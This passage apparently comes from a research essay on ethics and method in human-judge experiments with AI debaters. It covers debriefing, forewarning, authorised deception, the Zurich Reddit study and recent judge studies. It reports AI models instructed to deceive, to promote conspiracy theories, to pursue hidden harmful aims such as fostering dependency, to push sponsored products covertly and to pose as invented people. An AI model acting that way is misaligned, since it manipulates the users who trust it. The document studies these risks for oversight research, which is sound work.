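The people it had misled then received a corrective debriefing in two stages. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked with an ordinary copy of GPT-4o, which had been given the full transcript of the earlier conversation and the misleading model's instructions, and which rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

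In Study 2, 814 people talked to the standard GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4 after the correction, again ending below where it started. One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the claim at 49. The rating rose to 99 after the misleading conversation and fell to 10 after the correction. Few people moved that far, but a debriefing may have to reverse a shift of that size.

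Study 4 tested four newer models on 1,272 people. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories and often argued against them, so belief fell even when the researchers had asked it to mislead. The other three models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and the corrective conversation again reversed the effect. This time the researchers also gave the corrective conversation to people who had heard the case against their theory, and those people kept their more accurate beliefs. This makes it less likely that participants were simply moving back from whatever they had heard last.

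These are the best results yet for anyone hoping to run judge experiments on real subjects. The correction addressed the exact claims each person had heard and came within minutes. It worked even though AI models did both the misleading and the correcting. The researchers excluded people with firm convictions, and the correction might have worked less well on them.

### What the correction leaves open

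Costello and colleagues asked people to rate their belief immediately after the correction and did not contact them again. Later ratings matter because a conversation with a model can have lasting effects on belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still as large two months later.

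This finding shows that one conversation with an AI model can change what people believe for months. That is encouraging for the correction, which is the same kind of conversation, but the effect of a misleading conversation may last just as long. If the 13.6-point effect from Study 1 lasts in full, the 19.2-point correction would have to keep at least about 71% of its strength for people to end up no more convinced than when they arrived. If half of the correction wore off, they would be four points more convinced. Nobody knows whether this happens, because finding out would take a delayed test of people who had been both misled and corrected.

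The study may also have changed people's beliefs about AI. In Study 1, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the accurate ones. But an analysis of all four studies, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, found that accurate conversations raised trust more. The researchers measured trust only before the debriefing. People who already trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, so a participant who left with more trust might be easier for the next model to mislead. Learning about the deception may instead have reduced participants' trust to below where it began.

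Misleading conversations also made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned. The researchers did not check whether the debriefing reversed this. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because belief in the red jacket persisted so strongly after a debriefing that mentioned only the camera.

A model can also mislead without saying anything false, which makes debriefing harder. In Study 3, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and it still raised belief by 4.6 points. In Study 1, even the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations raised belief by 10.7 points. A corrective model told to rebut false claims may find little to rebut in such a conversation. The case against the niece also misleads through true statements, so the debriefing has to explain what those statements left out.

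The results on whether people pass false beliefs on are somewhat reassuring. In Study 4, participants wrote a social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though nobody published anything. After conversations with each of the two models that had the largest effect, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by about nine percentage points, but neither increase was statistically significant. People may be careful in public because sharing something false damages their reputation, and they may be less careful in private, such as when a sister asks for advice.

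Participants had agreed to talk about a theory with an AI model, and the researchers left them less inclined to believe it than when they arrived. This result is only partly welcome. One could call it unwanted persuasion, especially as the corrective model worked on participants in much the same way as the misleading one. Greene and Murphy say researchers are ethically obliged to leave participants as they found them, and by that standard the correction went too far.

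Taken strictly, though, the standard would require an experimenter to stop correcting once a judge was again only half convinced of a falsehood, which seems perverse. The psychologists' duty to correct misconceptions suggests aiming for accurate beliefs. Most participants in the conspiracy studies moved closer to the truth, since automated fact-checking rated 91% of their theories false. But it rated 2% true, and a correction could have moved the people who chose those further from the truth. Judge experiments normally avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the right answer. Where the debate touches on politics, the experimenter can correct the facts and leave the judge's opinions alone, for example by explaining what is known about a vaccine's side effects without saying that schools should require it.

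### A debriefing for judges

Few researchers find out whether their debriefings work. *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 346 papers, published between 2016 and 2021, that exposed people to misinformation about the real world. Only 27% reported any debriefing, and just one reported measuring its effect. Debriefing is probably more common than these papers suggest. When the reviewers surveyed the papers' authors, those who replied said they had debriefed participants in 73% of cases, although only 37.5% of the same papers mentioned it. Some authors who had asked people to rate a list of common myths seemed not to think they had exposed anyone to misinformation, but a researcher who commissions the case against the niece would find that hard to claim.

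The evidence supports a debriefing along these lines:

1. Before recruiting anyone, the researcher writes a rebuttal of each misleading claim in the prepared arguments, including the true statements that give a false impression. If an AI model argues live, the researcher saves the transcript and has a second model draft the rebuttals from it, with a person checking them against the known answer.
2. As soon as the judge has given a verdict and answered the main questions, the experimenter gives the correct answer and goes through the claims that this judge read. Falsehoods that appeared only in other judges' debates stay out, since they would confuse people. If the experimenter gave a false assurance about the debaters, the experimenter corrects that as well.
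3. The experimenter explains why the argument was persuasive and warns that it may still feel convincing later.
4. The judge says in their own words what was wrong with the argument and acknowledges that the claim is false. A judge who can't do this gets a further explanation.
5. The judge may withdraw their data. Everyone who started the study later receives the correction in writing, and an online study has a button for leaving early that leads to the debriefing.

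Miketta found that people given false negative feedback about themselves still felt the effects a day or more after a debriefing. Judges who named the niece may feel stupid, and the experimenter can't retract the bad news because they really were wrong. The experimenter should tell them how many other people made the same mistake.

The number of rebuttals could become a problem with newer models. In Study 4 of the conspiracy experiments, fact-checking rated 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims in favour of the theories as false, and conversations typically contained 10 to 20 checkable claims for the assigned side. A judge might have to read more than a dozen corrections. Researchers could reduce that number by limiting the length of the arguments or forbidding invented facts, though both would weaken the attack.

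To test the debriefing, a researcher could randomly assign people to a misleading debate followed by the full correction, or to a debate on an unrelated subject. Everyone would rate the false claim before the debate, afterwards, and again a week and two months later. A different research team would send the later invitations, so that participants would be less likely to give the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. The later surveys would also ask about trust in AI and related beliefs, and would measure belief in the falsehood indirectly, for example by asking what advice the participant would give a friend.

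To show that the debriefing worked, the researcher has to show that the groups do not differ after two months, which takes a fairly large sample. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the researcher needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of five points in either direction. If half drop out, the study has to begin with about 860 in each group, and the researcher should report how the missing people had answered before they left.

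With a harmless subject, such as which way toilets flush, the researcher could add a third group that hears the misleading argument and is corrected only after the last survey. The researcher could then see how much of the false belief fades without a correction. In a debate about vaccines, the researcher would have to omit that group, as Greene and Murphy did, and accept a less certain answer.

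## How much a warning changes the test

An experimenter who warns judges beforehand has less to explain afterwards and may have fewer false beliefs to correct. But judges who expect a trick read more suspiciously, so testing them may make people look harder to fool than they usually are. If 30% of warned judges accuse the niece when 60% of unwarned judges would have, a company that relied on the first figure would get twice as many mistakes as it expected from supervisors who were off guard.

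The usual reply is that supervisors in a real debate system would be on guard, because they would know that two AI systems were competing to persuade them. Testing people who didn't know this would be like testing airport screeners who had never heard that some passengers smuggle weapons.

Results from warned judges apply to the people who will use the system only if those people know what the judges knew. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor probably assumes that it is trying to help. A consultancy experiment can represent this person, but not if the experimenter tells judges that a coin toss decided whether the adviser would lie, because hardly anyone takes advice from a source they expect to lie half the time.

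Many supervisors would fall in between. An employee who checks an AI system's reports may have heard in training that the system could deceive people, and then have read 500 accurate reports in a row. This employee knows that lies are possible but doesn't expect one. How often judges expect a lie may therefore matter more than whether anyone has warned them.

### The same speech, heard by two judges

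Two judges in the theft study each hear a single adviser accuse the niece. One judge thinks that 95% of advisers are honest. The experimenter has told the other that only 50% are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount by which each should change their mind, under these assumptions:

- Only the gardener and the niece could have taken the watch, and at first each seems equally likely.
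- An honest adviser always accuses the thief, and a dishonest one always accuses the innocent suspect.
- Both judges think a speech this convincing is twice as likely when the adviser is accusing the real thief.
- Both notice the soil on the study carpet, and think it three times as likely to be there if the gardener is guilty.

If h is the chance that the adviser is honest, the odds that the niece is guilty are h/(1 − h) × 2 × 1/3. For the trusting judge they are 19 × 2/3, or about 12.7 to 1. For the warned judge they are 1 × 2/3, or about 0.67 to 1, so the gardener is more likely to be the thief. The table shows the probability each judge should assign to the niece's guilt at each step.

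| What the judge has considered | Trusting judge (95%) | Warned judge (50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| The adviser accuses the niece | 95% | 50% |
| The speech is convincing | 97% | 67% |
| There is soil on the carpet | 93% | 40% |

The accusation alone moves the trusting judge by 45 points but doesn't move the warned judge. If neither had noticed the soil, both would have named the niece, and a researcher who recorded only verdicts would have concluded that the warning made no difference. When both notice it, the warning reverses the verdict. So even a researcher who knew exactly how much a warning reduced trust couldn't use the error rate of warned judges to calculate that of unwarned judges without knowing what other evidence the judges had.

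Suspicion can also make judges less accurate. If the adviser had honestly accused the gardener, and the judges had noticed an equally strong clue against the niece, the warned judge would have rejected a true accusation. Where 95% of advisers are honest, a judge who always believes them is right 95% of the time. If an experiment shows judges only false arguments, any increase in suspicion will look like an improvement.

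Real judges don't do this arithmetic. Someone who is told that half of all advisers lie may still trust a fluent adviser about as much as before.

### Forewarning before AI

Psychologists have studied warnings about persuasion since the 1960s. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined 17 comparisons of people who were warned before hearing a persuasive message with people who weren't. On average, the warned groups' attitudes changed by 0.38 standard deviations less. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the typical warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of the unwarned. But in seven comparisons with people who received neither warning nor message, the warned groups still moved slightly towards the message. Wood and Quinn note that experimenters usually avoid warning participants, partly because they want to maximize the message's effect.

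The effect of a warning varies widely around this average, depending on how much the topic matters to participants. In six experiments that varied this, warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic would soon affect participants and by 0.01 when it would not. In one case of the first kind, students heard that their own university was about to introduce new examinations. The story about a stolen watch in the theft study doesn't affect the judges, so a warning might do very little there and much more in a debate about the judge's own medical treatment.

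This inference is uncertain because the people in these experiments were defending opinions they already held. Wood and Quinn think a warning works by prompting people to rehearse the arguments for their own side, but a judge who has just met the niece doesn't have a side yet. Paying judges for correct verdicts might make them think harder, but they would still have no prior opinion to defend.

Warnings also seem to work only while people are paying attention to them. In three experiments where participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, the warning had no significant effect. This is a problem for the reply about real debate systems, because a supervisor who knows that one debater may be lying could have stopped thinking about it by the fourth debate of the afternoon. A judge who read the warning two minutes ago would be a poor stand-in for that supervisor.

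Warned people may shift towards a message's position before they hear it. Across 20 comparisons, people still waiting for the message had moved towards its position by 0.37 standard deviations, and they moved furthest when they expected it to come from an expert. Wood and Quinn suggest that people give way early to avoid feeling gullible later. A researcher who wants a judge's initial opinion should therefore ask for it before giving the warning.

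Warning people about false news can also make them doubt true news. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) showed Americans six false political headlines and three true ones. Some participants first read general advice about misleading articles. Others saw tags saying that fact-checkers disputed particular headlines or had rated them false. The general advice lowered the average rating of untagged false headlines only from 1.96 to 1.90 on a four-point accuracy scale, while a "Rated false" tag lowered it to 1.62. The general advice also lowered belief in the true headlines by 0.12 points, so participants became warier without becoming noticeably better at telling true from false.

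An experimenter can't label the niece's accuser as false without ending the test, but could explain how a trick works without saying who will use it. Clayton and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang that supports this approach. People who read how misinformation keeps influencing readers after a correction resisted that influence better than people who read only that the media don't always check their facts. Neither warning removed the influence completely.

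### Warnings about AI persuaders

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that such models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%. In the second of the two experiments, also telling some participants which way the model would argue made no significant difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

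Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, came closer to comparing disclosure levels. They asked 1,500 British adults to talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. One group received no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The server never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot couldn't adjust its arguments to them.

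Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Participants learned more from the instructions, even though the researchers had presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Without that hint, people might have been more trusting, and the instructions might have made a bigger difference.

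A shopping experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of a catalogue of electronic books as sponsored, then let people choose a book with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot pushed the sponsored books without saying so, 61.2% of people chose one. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored", 55.5% did. The difference isn't statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 12 points. On average, only 35.1% of the books that warned shoppers identified as favoured were really sponsored, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

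One explanation, suggested by Wood and Quinn's results on involvement, is that a warned shopper has little reason to resist. Choosing a free book matters less than a political conviction, and a sponsored book may be a good one. A judge has more reason to resist, because accusing the niece is a mistake no matter who recommends it. But political attitudes and taste in books have no correct answers, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs, which a judge experiment tests.

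In one condition, Salvi and colleagues also told the chatbot to conceal that it was promoting anything. Fewer shoppers noticed the promotion, but the concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, and only 40.7% chose a sponsored book. This suggests that the best attack may depend on whether the judge is watching for manipulation.

### Agreeing to be misled, and still responding

*Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process* (Martin and Katz, 2010) tested whether authorised deception puts people on guard, using 40 adults, most of them students. The experimenters applied heat to each participant's arm and compared a supposed painkilling cream with an ordinary one, though both were the same moisturiser. During the early trials they secretly turned down the heat under the "painkiller" so that it seemed to work, and then they tested both creams at the same temperature.

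Half the participants read a consent form that included Miller and colleagues' statement that the investigators had intentionally misdescribed parts of the study. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, the false painkiller reduced pain by 1.05 points in this group and 1.40 in the other. Nine of the 20 who had read the statement wondered whether the drug was real, as did seven of the 20 who had not. Nobody refused to take part or withdrew their data. Afterwards, 19 of the 20 in the first group said they would rather have known about the deception, though 17 of the 20 in the other group were content not to have known.

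Martin and Katz conclude that the warning does not affect the size of the placebo effect, but their study was too small to show this. The difference of 0.35 points has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so they could easily have missed a halving of the placebo effect.

The result may also not carry over to arguments. The participants had felt the cream work, or thought they had, and the statement gave no hint that the researchers had misdescribed the cream. A judge who reads that at least one debater will try to make them accuse an innocent person knows what kind of deception to watch for. This is awkward for the consent-based view, because the more judges learn from a consent form, the more likely it is to change how they read.

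Some researchers avoid the problem by using the term "authorised deception" loosely. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative AI models, uses it to describe its method. The study's ethics statement records that participants knew the procedures and gave consent, but not that anyone had told them to expect deception. By contrast, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers told an AI persuader that its users had signed a waiver accepting that it might lie to them, and instructed it to build rapport and win their trust.

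### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich decided not to warn anyone. For four months from November 2024, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, as Willison (2025) recounts in a blog post. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards.

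In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told members that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A second model had guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts so that the replies could be tailored to them. The university's ethics commission had approved a study of values-based arguments, but according to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

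The researchers told the moderators that revealing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. According to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, their draft reported that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones.

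The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought it had harmed the forum, since members could no longer be confident that they were talking to people. Economists have a similar worry about losing the trust of a shared pool of participants, but the forum's members had never signed up for a study.

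The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny. At first it declined to oppose publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. After the public outcry, it told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

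The researchers had a reasonable concern about realism. A downloaded copy of a forum can't show whether a live reply changes its reader's mind, and people who know they are in a study may behave differently from people who have posted an opinion of their own accord. But disclosure might not have made the study unfeasible, as the researchers claimed it would. Every reply on r/changemyview is openly an attempt to persuade, so they hid who wrote the replies but not their purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which people found a conversation about as persuasive whether they believed they were talking to an AI model or a person. If that holds on a forum, volunteers who knew that some replies came from a model could have produced similar results.

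The moderators would probably have refused, which was a practical obstacle but hardly a reason not to ask them. The researchers could also have hidden the use of AI without inventing identities, by posting the arguments without claiming to be anyone in particular. A psychologist who had to show that no honest method was feasible would have found the invented identities especially hard to defend.

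### The same attacks at every disclosure level

None of these experiments measures how often a warning prevents a wrong verdict. A researcher could measure this by randomly assigning judges to the four disclosure levels, from full disclosure to the false assurance, and showing every group the same attacks. The arguments would concern fictional crimes, so that a failed debriefing did little harm, and the researcher would fix their wording in advance. About 350 judges per level would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 30% from one of 40%, which means 1,400 people for consultancy and another 1,400 for debate.

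Each judge would read four true cases and four false ones in random order, and give a verdict and a probability for each. The true cases would show whether a warning had made judges more discerning or only more suspicious. Before the debriefing, the researcher would ask the judges what the adviser had been trying to achieve, as the researchers did in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics. The answers would show whether judges had understood the warning, and how many in the silent group had guessed the adviser's aim.

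A consent form that describes the deception is itself a warning. Every group would have to sign the same form, so it could say only that the researchers will explain some aspects of the study at the end. Supporters of authorised deception might find this too vague for the group that receives the false assurance, and economists would object to that group whatever the form said. The researchers could therefore run the other three groups first. If nearly everyone in the silent group assumed that the adviser was honest, the false assurance would add little, and the researchers could leave it out.

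The choice of attacks matters as much as the choice of warnings. If the researcher chose attacks by testing them only on warned judges, the experiment could miss the ones that work best on trusting judges. So the researcher would test a large set of attacks on two pilot groups, one fully informed and one told nothing, and take the ten most misleading from each. With four false cases per judge, about 70 judges at each warning level would read each of the 20 attacks, which is enough to distinguish an attack that fools 20% of them from one that fools 50%.

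If a warning lowers the share of judges who accuse the innocent suspect after reading each attack, but leaves the attacks ranked in much the same order, researchers can search for the most dangerous attacks using fully informed judges. They would need unwarned judges only to measure how often those few attacks succeed. If the ranking changes, a search among informed judges could miss the attacks most dangerous to a person who trusts their adviser.

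## What recent judge experiments did within these limits

Researchers who tested misleading AI arguments on people in 2025 and 2026 had no comparison of different levels of disclosure to guide them. Their most important choice was what to ask people about. Some asked about invented crimes, where a wrong verdict harms nobody. Others asked about COVID-19, new technologies or everyday personal problems, where people already hold beliefs that can be exploited and where a mistake can do harm.

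### Invented crimes

Liu and colleagues built their debates from four short detective stories with known solutions. They left out stories about serious crimes to spare participants discomfort. In one story they used, a quarterback is missing because his mother, who thinks football is dangerous, has locked him in the TV room. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had been most likely to convict.

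Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 debates in all. In each altered debate, one side used one of four manipulative styles: anchoring the judge to facts from the opening speeches, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon, or padding the argument with extra words. For each story and style, Liu and colleagues made two debates in which the culprit's accuser used the style and two in which the innocent suspect's accuser did, so they could measure the effect of the style separately from the effect of being right.

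Before any person read the altered debates, six language models judged them. The researchers kept a debate only if the style changed at least one model's verdict in its favour and none against it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The models replaced a pilot group, so no person had to read the rejected versions. However, the arguments that sway language models may not be the ones that would sway most people.

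The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific and analysed 369, after excluding those who read implausibly fast or failed a check on the story. Each judge read one debate without seeing the original story. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a manipulative style and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The researchers estimated an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the speaker using the manipulative style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the gap between those two figures. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant.

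In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker's suspect, slightly more than when the first speaker used a manipulative style. Only 72 judges read a plain debate, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the study is stronger evidence that it matters which side uses a manipulative style than that using one helps a debater.

Judges were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance. They did better when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%) than when the innocent suspect's accuser did (41%), which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the first speaker has an advantage. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

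The researchers had forbidden debaters to invent anything, but one of the mysteries shows how a debater can mislead people without doing so. A diamond necklace disappears during a party. The thief wears pointed heels, which leave dents in the carpet, and an innocent colonel wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those who were wrong had decided that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets, which was true even though he hadn't taken it.

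### Subjects people already have views about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues looked for judges with strong opinions. From 650 people they chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims that researchers had already checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that pregnant women with the virus are at higher risk of severe illness. The study also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

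To help the AI advisers mislead, the researchers searched the web for articles supporting the false version of each claim, sometimes deliberately searching unreliable sites, and gave the advisers these articles to cite. The consultant's instructions said that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge had switched to the wrong answer by the end of 71 of them. Judges with mainstream beliefs switched in 46 of 76 such sessions (61%), and sceptics in 25 of 64 (39%). Each judge took part in several sessions, so these figures are less certain than they would be for 140 separate people. A study of fictional thefts could not have found such a difference, because judges don't have mainstream or sceptical beliefs about invented events.

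Judges lost far fewer correct beliefs in debate than in consultancy, but the comparison probably overstates debate's advantage a little. The researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already done the consultancy sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. These judges were also more practised by then, and perhaps warier of AI advisers.

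Carro and colleagues chose real subjects that people rarely feel strongly about. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses). Before the debates, they asked judges about each general topic, so that about half of the 507 participants started with the right belief and half with a wrong one. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

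Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, and it finished only about nine points ahead.

Carro and colleagues required the debater defending a false statement to argue consistently with the false general belief behind it. A judge who lost confidence in the true answer could end up misunderstanding the whole topic. To test whether a debate's effect spreads, the researchers asked some judges about a different statement from the same topic afterwards. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, not a statistically significant improvement. If a correct belief can spread, a false one probably can too, so a debriefing limited to the debated statement might leave other false beliefs uncorrected.

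*The Hidden Puppet Master* covered the most personal topics. Its 1,035 participants, in the United States and Britain, each chose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some talked with a neutral assistant. For the others, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the person more dependent on the chatbot, or beneficial. This resembles a consultancy, rather than a debate, in which the adviser conceals its purpose. In some conditions the model also received the participant's personality scores and values so that it could tailor its arguments. At each turn it could use one of three randomly drawn tactics, such as inducing guilt or making people doubt what they wanted.

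Participants' agreement with a related statement moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100. That figure overstates the manipulation, because it counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked with the neutral assistant. Participants whose model had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, which is a more useful result.

### What the judges knew

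None of the four papers describes a false assurance. Where the papers do describe the instructions, the researchers withheld information instead.

To make sure judges understood the instruction to pick the side accusing the actual culprit, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who twice failed a question about it. Judges also did a practice debate and learned the right answer to it. The researchers didn't mention manipulative styles until after the verdict because they didn't want judges to look for them.

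They then asked judges which side had seemed more biased, explaining that bias meant features of style or reasoning that might sway a verdict. Of the 297 judges who had read an altered debate, 88 correctly named the manipulated side. Those 88 had chosen the manipulated side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges who had read an altered debate.

The results do not show that judges who notice manipulation can resist it, or that a warning would protect them. Judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and someone who has already rejected a side may be readier to call it biased. Nearly half of the judges who had read a plain debate also reported bias. Judges who correctly named the manipulative side were no better at finding the culprit (52% were right, compared with 51% of the others), which makes sense because the manipulative styles were as likely to accompany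 a true accusation as a false one.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges accepted terms and conditions and read guidelines on how to interpret the arguments, but the paper does not give the wording. The wording matters most for consultancy, because the 71 reversals would be much more troubling if judges took the consultant for an honest expert than if they knew the researchers had assigned its answer at random.

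*The Hidden Puppet Master* includes its consent form. Participants read that they would talk with an AI system, that they might encounter "mild persuasive language", and that the researchers would explain more at the end. The form didn't mention that the model might have a hidden aim, so participants agreed to receive incomplete information but not to be misled.

The form also described the conversation as being about a "fictional everyday scenario". That description is doubtful, because participants chose the question themselves and rated how plausible it was that they would ask it. The beliefs they reported were also about real life, such as whether risky investments are generally worthwhile or whether companies act in their users' interests. Someone deciding whether to join could easily have expected an exercise about an imaginary person.

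### Review and debriefing

The table compares the arrangements. "Not reported" means only that the paper is silent, since researchers often debrief participants without mentioning it in print.

| Study | Subject matter | Disclosure level | Permitted falsehoods | Review | Debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Four fictional mysteries | Full about one side being wrong; silence about manipulative styles until after the verdict | False accusations and bad reasoning, but no invented facts | Board did not class the study as human-subjects research | Not reported |
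| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Real claims about COVID-19 | Not reported (wording of the guidelines not given) | False answers, backed by misinformation from the web | Ethics board approved | Not reported |
| Carro and colleagues | Real claims about science and technology | Informed consent; main text does not describe the instructions | False statements, argued in line with a false general belief | University of Buenos Aires ethics committee approved | Main text does not mention one |
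| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Everyday advice, described as fictional | Silence about the hidden aim; notice that some details would come later | Hidden aims and manipulative tactics, with no ban on false claims | Review board approved | Full explanation of the hidden aim and the research |

The board's decision about the detective stories is a little surprising, because Liu and colleagues were measuring how easily their judges could be swayed, not just paying them to rate texts. The paper doesn't give the board's reasons. The decision meant that the study had no formal review, although the researchers still obtained informed consent and considered the risk minimal. The lack of review mattered little when the worst outcome was a false belief about a character in a story. If a board classified a debate about cancer treatment in the same way, nobody independent would check whether patients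 left with the right answer.

The COVID-19 study had the most to correct. In about 313 of its 896 sessions, the judge's final answer was wrong, though many of those judges had started out wrong. A corrective debriefing would have had to address the advisers' sources as well as their conclusions. According to two language models' ratings of the transcripts, the advisers relied mainly on conflicting evidence and seldom on emotional appeals or building rapport. A judge who remembers an article that seemed to contradict the scientists needs to know what was wrong with it.

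*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports the fullest debriefing. Participants learned what the model had been trying to do and rated how morally wrong that was. They could also ask the research team questions and withdraw their data. However, the researchers measured beliefs only before and after the conversation, so they can't say whether the debriefing reversed the change. They also don't describe rebutting the model's specific claims. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues rebutted such claims and measured beliefs again after the debriefing.

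Some of the beliefs would have been hard to correct in any case. One statement was that overworking can improve life outcomes, and whether it does depends partly on what someone wants from life. An experimenter can tell a participant that the model was secretly promoting overwork but, unlike the experimenter in the theft study, can't tell them the right answer.

A debriefing can misinform judges even when the questions are factual. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements themselves and acknowledge that no experts in the relevant fields verified them. If one of the supposedly true statements were false, it would slightly distort the results. It would do more harm in a debriefing, because the researchers would tell a judge who had correctly rejected the statement that it was true.

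Software can't yet identify dangerous conversations reliably enough to replace any of this. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested nine automated measures of manipulation and persuasion on its transcripts. Only one correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs had moved, at 0.14. Language models' predictions of each participant's final rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but were typically wrong by about 15 points. A researcher who wanted to stop a conversation before it changed someone's beliefs too much would do better to ask the participant about those beliefs during it.

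### What fiction leaves out

The COVID-19 study shows the advantage of testing judges on fiction. A judge who wrongly accuses a fictional colonel can't catch a disease or give a relative bad advice as a result. The experimenter can therefore use a very misleading argument and skip the week-long follow-up without worrying about such harms.

But the judges had first encountered the colonel a few minutes earlier, so his accuser had no existing feelings about him to exploit. Outside the laboratory, someone who wants to mislead people about a vaccine can appeal to their distrust of drug companies, their politics or their fear for their children. An experiment on fictional crimes can test padding, jargon and misleading emphasis, which work on almost any subject, but it can't test arguments that rely on what the judge already believes.

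The stakes are also much lower. Liu and colleagues had planned to pay judges an extra dollar for a correct verdict, but cut this to 50 cents because of their budget. A judge who could raise the chance of being right from 50% to 75% by rereading the debate carefully would gain 12.5 cents on average. Few people would reread a debate for that amount, whereas a patient choosing a treatment might reread everything.

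These differences may bias the results in opposite directions. Fiction may make people look easier to mislead than they are, because judges have no prior opinion to help them resist a persuasive speaker who contradicts the evidence. It may also make them look harder to mislead, because the speaker can't exploit their loyalties and fears. A researcher can't correct an error rate from the theft study for this without knowing which effect is larger, and finding that out would take an experiment on a real subject.

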